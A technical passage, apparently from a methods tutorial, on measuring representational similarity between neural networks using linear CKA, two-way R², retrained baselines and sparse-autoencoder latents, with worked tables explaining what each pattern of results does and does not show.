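This can happen even if categories account for a minority of the variance. Suppose the stimuli belong to ten equally common categories, and two networks arrange the category averages identically, at equal distances from one another. These averages occupy nine dimensions and account for 30 per cent of the variance. The other 70 per cent is detail within categories, spread evenly over 500 dimensions, and the networks share none of it. We calculate that linear CKA is 0.91, because the nine high-variance dimensions dominate it, while R² is 0.30. If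 we show the networks stimuli from a single category, CKA is 0.

In the challenge's pool of vision models, the lowest-capacity models had the highest CKA. *Dogs aren't Cars* suggests that these models lack room for details of their own and rely on the category signal that any competent classifier produces. When the stimuli were all dogs, differences between architectures appeared. Capacity isn't the same as the number of neurons in a layer, so this result doesn't contradict the formulas for superposition. But if low-capacity networks can have the highest scores, compression is not always the main influence on CKA.

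A score from dogs alone covers a narrower set of features, so it isn't simply more accurate. Breeds are categories too, and could dominate the score if the networks learned to tell them apart. It is better to report one score for the full set of stimuli and another after subtracting each category's average response. A large gap between the two would show that much of the similarity comes from categories.

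### Comparing a narrow and a wide network

Suppose we want to compare a layer of 500 neurons in one network with a layer of 2,000 neurons in another. We first decide what we want to know. The raw scores may be enough if a linear readout will use the activity, but here we ask whether the two networks encode the same features. We also choose the layers in advance so that we don't have to correct for picking the best pair.

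Next we calculate stimulus-corrected CKA, and R² in both directions on held-out stimuli. Then we train a second copy of each network from a different random seed and calculate the CKA between copies as a baseline, to estimate how much of the difference we would see without changing the architecture.

The table gives our calculations for three situations, assuming white features, random projections and many stimuli. In the first, the two networks have the same 4,000 features. In the second, each has 4,000 features and they share half. In the third, the narrow network has only 1,000 features, all of which the wide network also has. Copies of the same network share all their features.

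| Score | Same 4,000 features | Half of 4,000 shared | Narrow has 1,000 of wide's 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, narrow and wide | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| R², narrow predicts wide | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| R², wide predicts narrow | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| CKA, two narrow copies | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| CKA, two wide copies | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| CKA relative to the baselines | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
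| R², narrow's true features predict wide | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| R², wide's true features predict narrow | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Regression between neurons gives the same results in the first and last columns, although the networks share all their features in one case and only some in the other. We can tell the two cases apart using the baselines. If we divide the CKA between the narrow and wide networks by the geometric mean of the two baselines, the compression factors cancel and leave the feature overlap u, even if we don't know how many features there are.

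This ratio is reliable only if copies of a network pack their features as differently as the two architectures do. Suppose the networks have the same 4,000 features, but the correlation in interference is 0.1 between two copies of a network and 0 between the narrow and wide networks. The baselines rise to 0.20 and 0.40, and the ratio falls to 0.68. If the copies share only some of their features, the ratio is too high instead.

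We should also estimate the effective dimensionality of each layer's activity to determine how many stimuli we need. In the first column, the effective dimensionality would be about 444 for the narrow layer and 1,333 for the wide one. Without correcting for the limited number of stimuli, the chance level of CKA between these layers would be about 0.42 with 1,000 stimuli and 0.07 with 10,000.

Neuron correction is appropriate only if one of the systems is a recording from a random sample of neurons. If we apply it to complete layers, we should rotate the neurons at random and recalculate the corrected score. A large change would mean that the neurons don't behave like independent draws, and we should discard the score.

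The last step is to train several SAEs with different seeds on each network separately, and use their latents to predict the other network's neurons. We compare the results with those from the original neurons, an SAE with random weights, and an ordinary non-linear regression with as many hidden units as the SAE has latents. All four methods should use the same fitting stimuli and the same test stimuli. If the SAEs recovered the features perfectly, the R² values would match the last two rows of the table, and their geometric mean across the two directions would again be u.

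### What different results mean

| Result | What we may conclude | What we may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| CKA and both R² values are near 1 | The networks share most of their variance, in nearly the same linear arrangement | That weak features match, or that individual neurons do |
| CKA is high but R² is low | A few strong directions match, perhaps because of shared categories | That most features are shared |
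| CKA is low but both R² values are high | A linear map connects the networks, but they weight or mix directions differently | That superposition lowered the CKA |
| R² is much higher in one direction | The better predictor contains more of what a linear map needs | Whether it has more features or compresses them less |
| CKA between the networks matches the baselines | The architectures differ about as much as copies do | That all their features are shared |
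| SAE latents predict better than neurons and both controls | The latents capture a non-linear relation, which superposition could explain | How many features are shared, or that superposition is the only cause |
| SAE latents and non-linear regression do equally well, and better than neurons | The networks have a non-linear relation | Whether superposition is present |
| Results differ greatly between SAE seeds | The SAEs don't identify a stable set of features | That the networks' features differ |
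| Every score is low | These methods found little in common for these stimuli | That the networks share no features |

When every score is low, the networks may have different features, or the SAEs may have failed to recover them. Comparing copies of the same network can help us tell which. If prediction between two copies of the narrow network is already poor without SAE latents, and the latents don't improve it, the SAEs probably failed, since the copies had the same architecture, data and training objective. If the latents clearly improve prediction between copies of each network but not between the narrow network and the wide one, the networks are more likely to have different features.
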